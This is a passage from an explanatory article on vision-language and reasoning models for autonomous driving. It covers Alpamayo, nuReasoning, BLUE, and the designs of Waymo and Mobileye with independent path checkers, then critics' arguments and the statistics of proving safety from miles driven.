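and learns to output the direction from noise to action, a − ε. Suppose the human driver braked at 2 metres per second squared, so a = −2, and the noise happens to be +1. The direction is then −3. When the car is driving, the network starts from fresh noise and takes, say, five steps of one fifth each. From +1, each step subtracts 0.6, and the value reaches −2.

The real network does this for all 128 numbers at once, using the backbone's internal values for the images and the trace. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, so one sample may pass the cones on the left and another may stop and wait. A network trained on squared error might instead average the two plans and drive slowly into the cones.

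The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, with 70 of them spent generating the reasoning trace. Generating the path with flow matching takes 9 milliseconds. It would take 222 milliseconds to generate the path one token at a time, using special tokens for accelerations and curvatures.

### Where the reasons come from

Recordings of human driving don't include the driver's reasons, so someone has to add them. Wang and colleagues found the reasons in existing datasets poor. For a scene with a construction worker at the roadside, one label contained only advice to follow his instructions, not what he was signalling or what the car should do. Other labels gave sunny weather as a reason for driving straight on, or explained the driver's action by events that had not happened yet.

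Their own labels, which they call the Chain of Causation, have a stricter form. The labeller chooses from seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and a label can include at most one speed decision and one steering decision. For a reaction to something like the cones, the labeller works from a moment half a second before the driver slows or steers. The labeller first watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that could matter. The labeller then watches the six seconds after it, picks the decision (here "out-of-lane nudge, left") and writes a sentence connecting it to the causes already noted.

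The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People label or verify roughly a tenth, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest. Much of the general knowledge in the traces therefore comes from a bigger model. This is a kind of distillation, which means training a small, fast model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The labelling model also gets the path the car actually took, so it is explaining a decision it already knows, and its explanation may be sensible without being the driver's reason.

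After training on these labels, Alpamayo-R1 goes through reinforcement learning. For each scene it generates several traces, each with a path, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A large reasoning model grades each trace from 0 to 5 against the reference label. Rewarding only this grade raised it from 3.1 to 4.5, but the paths got slightly worse and matched the traces less often. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for agreement between trace and path, and another for safe, smooth driving. With all three rewards, the rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent. Most of that drop came with the safety reward, which doesn't depend on the traces.

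### How much the reasoning helped

In open-loop tests, the reasoning traces helped most on difficult scenes, where the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path. The same model trained without traces averaged 0.99 metres, so the traces reduced the error by 12 per cent. A version that named its manoeuvres without giving reasons averaged 0.93 metres, so about half the improvement came from adding the reasons.

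The closed-loop gains look larger in percentage terms, but the evidence for them is weaker. In 75 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The share with close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent. This is the 25 per cent reduction given in the paper's abstract, but it amounts to about one scene, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not react to the car. When the researchers excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. In a separate comparison, switching from path tokens to flow matching raised that distance from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. I suspect that this change of decoder, which has nothing to do with reasoning, did more for safety than the reasoning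 traces did.

Wang and colleagues also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. They don't give the distance, and their example is a stop at a red light followed by a turn. The road test therefore shows that the system runs in real time, but it provides little evidence of how the system handles rare events.

NVIDIA has since released two successors. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) published in March, has a newer backbone and further reinforcement learning. It accepts navigation instructions in words, works with varying numbers of cameras and answers questions about the scene. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August. According to NVIDIA, it uses up to seven cameras to see all round the car, names its manoeuvres, draws boxes around the objects it refers to and can label other developers' recordings with reasons. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) gives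 scores for all three generations:

| Model | Parameters | Open-loop error (metres, lower is better) | Closed-loop score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | 10 billion | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Nearly all the improvement came with version 1.5, which was no bigger than its predecessor. More than tripling the parameters then cut the open-loop error by 5 millimetres, and the margins of error for the last two models' closed-loop scores overlap.

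OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's test of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super's 0.433. That supports the claim that general models already have much of the relevant knowledge. But the test grades explanations, so a high score doesn't show that a model can drive well.

The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, and NVIDIA intends carmakers to distil them into smaller ones. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with distilled models around the end of the year or early in 2027. Its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced AlpaGym, a system for reinforcement learning in simulation with traffic that reacts, which the original experiments lacked.

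### Learning from reasons without writing them

The Alpamayo-R1 results can't show whether a model improves because it learned from reasons or because it writes them out while driving. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. Its dataset, which Motional built with the University of California, Los Angeles, has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of candidate clips from Motional's driving logs, then people checked the hard ones and rejected nearly a fifth. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed how the car drove, so a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume who stayed on the pavement would not count.

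Each clip has three kinds of annotation. Spatial annotations record where things are and how they are moving, and decision annotations record what the car did and why. Counterfactual annotations rate other actions the car could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. In the cones example, driving straight on would be unsafe, and waiting behind the cones after the worker had waved the car through might be suboptimal. Gemini drafted the decision and counterfactual annotations, and experts corrected them. Before correction, the experts agreed with 85 per cent of the decision labels and 76 per cent of the counterfactual ones. The counterfactual ratings are judgements, since nobody drove the alternatives.

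Huang and colleagues then trained the same vision-language-action model several times on the same clips, changing only which annotations it learned from. They scored its five-second plans with

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

on a scale from 0 to 100. With no reasoning annotations, the model scored 65.0. Spatial annotations alone raised that to 70.6, decision annotations alone to 70.9, and all three kinds together to 73.1. Putting the average sub-scores into the formula suggests that about half of the eight-point gain came from the two safety terms, mostly from staying on the road, and much of the rest from driving more like the human.

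None of these models generated reasoning when they planned. The researchers trained another version that did, and it scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of the equivalent model that produced the path directly. It also took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. The explanations helped in training, but writing them out while planning did not improve the score. They probably helped because a model that must learn to reproduce the reason for a manoeuvre has to represent the cones and the worker, which it might ignore if it only had to copy the path.

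The same experiments suggest limits to how far general knowledge can replace examples. Alpamayo 1.5, with no training on these clips, scored 50.5, while two driving networks without a language model that had trained on them scored 55.7 and 57.9. The comparison is harsh on Alpamayo, which avoided collisions about as well as they did and lost most of its points for driving less like the recorded humans. I think another result is stronger evidence. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to a fifth of the training clips, the best model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The cut also reduced the total amount of data, which may explain part of the drop, but a model that could work out how to handle cones from general knowledge should have lost less. All of these tests were open-loop.

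### Unfamiliar scenes in closed loop

Closed-loop tests give even less support for having a model write while it drives. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that generates a short commentary before each movement. They ran it repeatedly on 220 simulated routes, with and without the commentary. The commentary improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of routes and made it worse on 23.6 per cent, with no clear effect on the rest.

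A wrong sentence probably does harm because the model uses it to plan the path. If the worker by the cones is telling traffic to stop, but the model writes that he is waving it through, it then plans from a confident false statement as well as a few ambiguous pixels.

BLUE is a small add-on network that uses SimLingo's internal values in each frame to predict whether generating text is likely to help. It turned text generation on in about a fifth of frames, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from 67 to 76 per cent. A rule that turned it on only for complicated routes reached 71 per cent. BLUE worked less well when Ling and colleagues moved it to a different driving model without retraining. Whether generating text helps seems to depend at least as much on the driving model as on how complicated the route is.

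They also tested BLUE on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with unfamiliar ones, such as animals crossing or a completely blocked road. This is the closest test of the argument from general knowledge, because the unfamiliar scenes differ from those in the training data. The table compares BLUE and SimLingo with BevAD, a camera-based network that does not reason in language, and with two planners that receive the true positions of everything from the simulator. One of these planners, PlanT 2.0, is learned, and the other uses hand-written rules.

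| System | Input | Success on familiar scenes (%) | Success on unfamiliar scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | One camera | 84.0 | 59.0 |
| BevAD | Six cameras | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| Rule-based planner | True positions | 97.0 | 95.3 |

BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate by 4 percentage points on unfamiliar scenes and 4.7 on familiar ones, so it improved the driving without narrowing the gap between the two, which went from 24 to 25 points. SimLingo with BLUE still fails two in five unfamiliar scenes. BevAD does clearly better without any commentary, although its five extra cameras may account for some of that.

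Better sensors alone would not close the gap. PlanT 2.0 is given the position of every obstacle, yet it succeeds on only 58 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. Nearly all of those scenes are passable, since the rule-based planner succeeds on 95 per cent of them. PlanT struggles to decide what to do about a blocked road, and general knowledge ought to help with that. SimLingo is far smaller than Alpamayo 2 Super and has much less of that knowledge, so a larger model might do better.

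## The case for large models inside a system with more sensors and an independent check

A larger model might know more about blocked roads, but it would also take longer to run, and a moving car has to react quickly. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026 by the robotaxi company Waymo, vision-language models (VLMs) reason well about what a scene means but are too slow, and too poor at judging space, to control a car alone. Waymo therefore has a VLM advise a faster network, which uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. A separate system checks each path before the car follows it.

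Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and they didn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Few companies could make that comparison, but the article gives no figures from it. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants rivals and regulators to adopt favour a company with a long head start. For instance, one of Waymo's ten lessons is that nothing can replace fully driverless miles, and Waymo has over 200 million of them. Its low crash rates don't settle the argument either, because they reflect the whole system and don't show how much each part contributes.

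### What a delay costs

At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels 3 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds and 60 metres during a delay of 2 seconds. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, so the 2-second delay more than doubles the stopping distance compared with braking immediately.

Whether a VLM is too slow depends on the model and the computer. Alpamayo-R1 generated a short reasoning trace and a path in 99 milliseconds on a powerful processor. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 3 metres in that time. The nuReasoning model that wrote out its reasoning took 1.7 seconds, during which the same car would travel 51 metres. Waymo's posts give no timings for its own VLM, so its claim that a VLM is too slow is plausible for a large model but doesn't rule out a fast small one.

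Delay also matters less for some facts than for others. If a vehicle is burning 300 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can take two seconds to recognise the danger and still have 240 metres left, and the fire will still be burning. But if a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 13 metres per second in a town, the car will reach her before a two-second answer arrives.

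### The parts of the Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the large model behind its cars. The model's fast part is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are long rows of numbers. During training, the encoder learns to produce embeddings that contain information useful to the next stage.

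The slow part is the driving VLM, which works mainly from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. The encoder and the VLM both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists written rationales among the model's outputs.

Waymo illustrates what the VLM adds with the example of a burning vehicle that has clear lanes beside it. The encoder can correctly detect that the lanes are free, and a planner with only that information might drive past the flames. The VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round. It can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals at a collision.

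This division of labour works well for the fire because the warning stays true for minutes and the encoder still handles the distances. It works less well for the police officer, who may switch from "come on" to "stop" within a second. Waymo's two posts also include no figures for how often the VLM interprets such scenes correctly, or how much worse the car drives without it.

The design addresses much of Tesla's objection to boundaries between parts of the system. Waymo trains the parts together, so training can use an error in the final path to adjust weights back through the system to the sensor input. The embeddings also carry details that a list of labels would discard. Waymo still keeps the list because its simulator and safety checks need explicit objects.

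### Teachers and students

The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers and distils them into smaller students. In general, a teacher's output can hold more information than a recording. A recording of the cones in the previous section might show one driver going left, while a teacher might assign 70 per cent to going left and 30 per cent to waiting, so the student would learn from a single scene that both are reasonable. Waymo reports that its students improve much faster with scale when they learn this way, though its post includes no scaling curves. The onboard system has the same structure as the large one, so the car presumably carries a small VLM too.

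A student model has less capacity than its teacher, so it can't keep everything the teacher learned. If training rewards average agreement with the teacher, the student may lose rare knowledge first, such as what to do about a burning vehicle.

Large models can also work offline, where latency hardly matters. Waymo's Critic, another model from the same family, searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has a similar tool called Meteor. The company's technology chief and chief executive describe it in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026).

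Meteor takes a mistake by the driving system, guesses the cause and looks for similar cases. In one example, it guessed that the system underrates people whose legs or head are hidden, and searched Mobileye's recordings for scenes such as feet hidden by a car bonnet. If the system does significantly worse on such scenes than on average, they go into its training data. The large model's general knowledge helps to find ambiguous scenes, and a faster network learns to resolve them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no figures for how much this improved the driving.

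### Letting a slow model advise a fast one

Inside the car, the fast network has to use the slow one's output without waiting for it. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that does this, which pairs a VLM of about four billion parameters with a driving network of 1.6 billion.

In a transformer, each token has a key, which determines how relevant it is to other tokens, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. When the VLM processes a scene, AutoMoT stores the resulting keys and values. At each later step, the driving network computes new keys and values from the latest camera and lidar data and uses both sets. It therefore combines a current view of the road with the VLM's slightly older interpretation, without waiting for the VLM to generate text.

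Running both parts at every step took 117.3 milliseconds, of which the VLM took 80.3. Reusing stored information from the VLM cut the total to 37 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 1.1 metres per step instead of 3.5. When that information was a second old, the average position error rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres.

Stale information did little measurable harm in this test, but the test was open-loop and averaged over many scenes, and in most ordinary driving an interpretation from a second ago is still right. The driving network may also have made little use of the VLM, in which case stale information would do no harm. AutoMoT had a success rate of 70 per cent on simulated closed-loop routes, against 67 per cent for TransFuser++, a driving network with no VLM. The 80.3 milliseconds cover only preparing keys and values, and writing out a chain of reasoning would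 take longer.

The AutoMoT researchers normally left the VLM unchanged and trained only the driving network. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the VLM on two driving datasets. Its score on questions about alternative driving actions rose from 18 to 68, but its accuracy on a test of counting objects in pictures fell from 81 to 52 per cent. Waymo also fine-tunes its VLM on driving data but wants it for its general knowledge, so it has to avoid the same loss. A larger model, or one that continues to train on general material, may lose less.

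### Checking each path

The decoder can still generate a dangerous path even when the advice is good. Thirumalai worries that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. Waymo's separate onboard system therefore checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. The Mercedes-Benz CLA also backs up NVIDIA's Alpamayo reasoning models with a classical system that runs in parallel, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*.

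In *SafetyNet* (2021), an early test of such a check, a learned planner proposed trajectories, and a fallback layer replaced any that, for example, left the road or ran into another agent's predicted path. The layer cut simulated collisions by 95 per cent. It also increased passive behaviour, a milder form of the freezing robot problem, by 29.5 per cent. The same gain is unlikely today because a better planner would leave the layer fewer bad trajectories to replace.

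A checker can reject only what it can detect as wrong using its own perception and rules. If the encoder lists the shape at the kerb as a bag and the checker works from that list, it will approve a path close to the shape, because passing close to a bag breaks no rule.

Suppose a planner proposes 100 dangerous paths in a million, and the checker catches 99 per cent of them, so one gets through. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 come from a perception error that the checker shares. All 20 get through, along with about one of the other 80. Even if the checker's rules were perfect, the 20 would still get through.

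It is unclear how much Waymo's checker shares with the system it checks. Waymo calls the layer independent in its August post, but its December post says the foundation model's own lists of objects help make safety validation in the car possible, and it includes signals for validating trajectories among the world decoder's outputs. General Motors has a similar arrangement. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues in *Compound AI* (2026) that an end-to-end model is still hard to inspect and validate when guardrails are placed around it. GM's design adds readable lists of tracked objects and maps, which both the trajectory generator and the guardrails can use. This makes failures easier to diagnose afterwards, but neither component would see a pedestrian left out of that shared information.

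Its rules also limit what the checker can catch. A path past the burning vehicle can stay in its lane, hit nothing and obey the speed limit. To reject it, the checker would have to recognise that fire is dangerous, which is the kind of knowledge the VLM is there to supply. Waymo's checker is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may let it recognise more kinds of danger, but also makes it harder to verify than a short list of rules.

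### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Mobileye tries to avoid shared errors by building subsystems that fail separately. It doubts that more data alone can make one network reliable enough. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a simple network learning from scenes that often have more than one right answer. Because of this ambiguity, each common scene shifts the weights partly at random. After T examples, the useful signal from an event with probability p has grown in proportion to p × T, and the accumulated random shift in proportion to √T. For the signal to stand out, T must grow as 1/p², so an event ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that deep networks do worse.

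Separate subsystems offer a cheaper route to reliability if their errors rarely coincide. Mobileye set out the arithmetic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Suppose each of three subsystems overlooks a danger with probability p, and the car follows the majority. The car overlooks the danger only if at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most

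3 × c × p²

where c is 1 if the errors are independent and rises as they become more likely to occur together. With p at one in 1,000 and independent errors, the limit is three in a million. If the subsystems always failed together, c would be 1,000 and the limit three in 1,000, so the formula would promise nothing better than a single subsystem.

Voting works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but three subsystems may place the edge of a lane in three different positions, leaving no majority. Mobileye therefore gives them different jobs. The Primary produces an answer, and the Guardian checks whether it is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's answer. A bad result still takes two failures, so its probability shrinks with p². For example, the Guardian might accept a wrong answer from the Primary, or reject a correct one when the Fallback is wrong.

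In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that feeding all the sensors into one network wastes this advantage. Lidar and radar measure distance fairly directly, while a network needs much more training to extract distance from camera images. Once the network has learned to use lidar and radar, it makes few errors from which it could learn to use the camera. In their simplified mathematical model, where each sensor fails independently once in 1,000 cases, the combined network takes about 1,000 times as long to get below that error rate as to learn the camera alone. Subsystems that train separately and then vote get below it easily.

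This is also an argument against Waymo's encoder, which fuses all three kinds of sensor in one network. Waymo told Axios that its models' perception was far better with all the sensors than with one or more removed. But that compares more sensors with fewer, whereas the dispute with Mobileye is about whether to combine their data early or late.

Subsystems with different sensors can still fail together. In simulations for *The Safety Shell* (2023), systems with two channels had more collisions when the same fault affected both channels' picture of the scene, and adding a third channel helped. Training data can also cause shared faults. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road as an example of an extremely rare scene. If the camera and lidar subsystems were both trained on data with hardly anyone lying down, both could fail to recognize him.

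Mobileye also has a slow vision-language model. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), it gives the planner structured guidance about what a scene means and never outputs a trajectory. A fast system under formal rules handles safety-critical control, with no generative model in the safety loop. This keeps hallucinations out of braking decisions, but Mobileye justifies the design by saying that the slow decisions "don't affect safety". That is hard to accept, because deciding whether to drive past a burning vehicle affects safety and depends on what the scene means.

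### Patronus, a prototype with rule-based parts

Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, built a small system of this kind in a driving simulator and then audited its failures. Twenty times a second, a rule-based planner draws up a menu of up to six options: carry on, shift slightly left or right, change lane left or right, or make an emergency stop. It rules out any moving option that passes too close to an obstacle. The margin it requires on each side of the car is

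margin = 0.40 + 0.05 × speed

in metres, with speed in metres per second. At the cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second, that is about 0.8 metres. Alpamayo 1.5 then chooses from what is left. It can slow the car down but can't make it go faster than the planner allows.

Alpamayo ran in compressed form on a consumer graphics card that it shared with the simulator, and typically took 11 seconds to answer. The simulation ran at about half real speed, so a car at cruising speed would have covered about 45 metres during the wait. The planner kept control throughout, using the latest answer available.

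Over 36 runs totalling 33 minutes of simulated driving, the car followed its default of continuing in its lane 91 per cent of the time. It spent 23 per cent of the time stuck, waiting for Alpamayo to suggest a way out, and five of the eight requests for help never produced a usable plan. Much of the trouble came from how the two parts were connected. The software looked for exact keywords, so it ignored sensible answers such as "Nudge to the right". Long prompts were cut off at the end, which could remove the menu of options. A veto on risky requests was never triggered, partly because the software had already converted requests to brake or swerve into ordinary menu options.

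The rule-based part had faults too. A mistake in its road-width check removed every lane change from the options. It also classed cyclists as vehicles, so they didn't get the extra protection it gave pedestrians. Four of the 36 runs included a collision. The check on each option may have contributed, because it used the current positions of other road users and didn't predict where they would go.

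Pal plans to fix these faults, and one researcher's prototype is weak evidence about Waymo's or Mobileye's systems. Unlike any real car's planner, the prototype's planner took exact positions from the simulator, even for pedestrians hidden behind parked lorries, so perception errors in the checker caused none of the collisions.

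## The case that neither scale nor reasoning will yield proven reliability

Extra sensors and a separate check may make a car safer, but its developer still has to prove how safe it is. Several well-known researchers doubt, for different reasons, that this will happen soon. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, thinks generative models can't exercise judgement when information is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of network and is building another kind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks distrusts demonstrations. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks there are too many rare, dangerous events to train for.

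### What the models may lack

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. She thinks the transport industry, among others, underestimates how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. Engineers can make a model always choose its most likely output, so randomness alone is a weak objection. But that output may still be wrong, and a small change in lighting may still alter it.

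Her stronger point is a section heading in an earlier IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*: "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". Bayes' rule gave an 11 per cent chance that the dark shape at the kerb was a child, but only because the calculation started from a prior and two likelihoods. A model has no sound basis for any of those numbers when an object is unlike anything in its training data, yet it still outputs a probability.

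People can sometimes tell that something is wrong before they know what it is. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because the scene felt odd. The dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and driving between the two would have caught the leash.

Cummings goes further on the podcast The Deep View, saying companies are never going to solve their cars' trouble in seeing the world correctly. That doesn't follow from the models being probabilistic. A model could learn to detect unfamiliar scenes and slow the car down, and experiments can measure how often it does. In her track tests, one driver-assistance system could not reliably detect an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour. This shows that a product on sale can be poor at detecting obstacles, but it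 is weak evidence about a robotaxi with lidar.

LeCun objects to how language models learn. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because they can't predict the results of their actions. He wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A car with a good world model could compare several manoeuvres before choosing one, even in a situation missing from its training data.

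*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains why the language-model method doesn't carry over to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do that for the next frame of a video, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder reduces the video to an abstract representation, and a predictor forecasts the next representation instead of the next image. The encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf, and keep the cyclist's position and speed. Engineers have to prevent the encoder from producing the same output for every video, because that output would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the scene.

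So LeCun rejects only one method of machine learning. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he pointed out that there are still no "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he also contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do.

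The gap is real, but a missing world model may not be the cause. "Completely helpless" is too strong, since Alpamayo-R1 steered a test car through city streets, and Jeon and colleagues found that driving networks implicitly predict other vehicles' movements, though mostly simple ones. LeCun's approach would also leave reliability unproven, because a learned world model can still be wrong in cases such as a sofa on a bicycle trailer.

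### Demonstrations and the heavy tail

A robot that completes a chore half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and its maker can publish only a successful one. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains of "humanoid theater", in which the homes are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) adds that whenever humanoids handle objects in front of visitors, a person is operating them remotely. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes, so he has seen how much messier real homes are than these sets.

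Brooks judges driverless cars mainly by how often a person has to intervene. He counts three groups of people behind Waymo's service: customer agents, staff who can give a car commands, and gig workers who do tasks such as shutting a door a passenger left open. His main concern is profit, but the measure also bears on whether models can handle the long tail, because staff resolve some cases that the car could not. He still thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding. He also expects "boxing in" language models to improve them more than further training will, which is close to Waymo's own view.

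Koopman's argument applies even to a product that works well every day. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and testers drive a billion miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, so the testers meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The testers again meet about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing those removes only 1 per cent of the risk, raising the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

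Real surprises are not all equally rare, and testers will meet the common ones first. Suppose, then, that the thousand commonest kinds each occur 50 times as often as the others:

| Kinds of surprise | Each occurs once in | Surprises per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 commonest | 2 billion miles | 0.50 |
| The other 99,000 | 100 billion miles | 0.99 |

Fixing all thousand kinds of surprise cuts the total from 1.49 to 0.99 per million miles, which leaves two-thirds of the risk if every surprise is equally harmful. A fleet that had driven 10 billion miles, as Tesla says its cars have, would have encountered only about a tenth of the other kinds. Encountering half of them would take about 69 billion miles.

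This example assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. Motional and NVIDIA hope that one fix can cover many, because a model that understood blocked roads in general might handle hundreds of kinds of blockage after learning from a few. Koopman replies that many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let her cross, then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until he turns the sign to "slow". A general understanding of stop signs isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

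Fixes can also fail when engineers already know about the problem. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed attempts to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California's regulators said Waymo's cars kept entering closed roadworks after corrective action earlier in 2026. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove. He calls this speculation, and Waymo says it doesn't use a pure end-to-end system.

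Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail". He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, so every mistake by a car in working order counts as one. Edge cases will certainly keep occurring under that definition, but nobody can work out from it how often. Koopman accepts that developers need to catch only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable to people. He thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible.

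### How many miles would be enough

A developer who can't list every surprise can still try to measure the total risk by driving. Suppose a car causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. At any rate above 3/n, then, n miles would have produced at least one death with a probability of more than 95 per cent. After n miles with no deaths, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

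r < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car is at least that safe, a developer would need

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes RAND's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

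Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. It would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of causing none would be e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. After a single death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

Aviation engineers had the same problem long before. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email to a list for safety engineers, that RAND's paper omits two aerospace analyses almost 25 years older. Another message in the same discussion gives the example of a claim that an airliner will have at most one accident in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing that claim would take 3 billion hours without an accident, so the flying done before certification provides almost no evidence for it.

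Once a fleet has had some deaths, its developer has to show that one nonzero rate is lower than another, and chance makes this harder. If the expected number of deaths is N, the actual number typically differs from it by about √N. Suppose a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09, and let m be the distance in hundreds of millions of miles. The expected gap between the two death counts is 0.218m, while the typical chance variation in the car's count is √(0.872m). For 95 per cent confidence, the gap has to be about 1.645 times that variation:

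0.218m = 1.645 × √(0.872m)

m = 1.645² × 0.872 / 0.218² ≈ 50

That is 5 billion miles, about 18 times the earlier figure. Even then the car would pass only about half the time, because its actual count is as likely to be above the average as below it. To have a four-in-five chance of passing, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles. If the car were only 10 per cent safer, both distances would more than quadruple.

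The calculation also treats the human rate as a fixed, known number. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the rate varies widely with conditions and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. For example, a fleet that avoids dangerous roads will look good against a national average that includes them.

### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same while it accumulates miles, but developers retrain their networks and release new versions, perhaps every week. Each update could make the earlier miles poor evidence of the current car's reliability. Koopman lists this first among his objections to calculations like RAND's.

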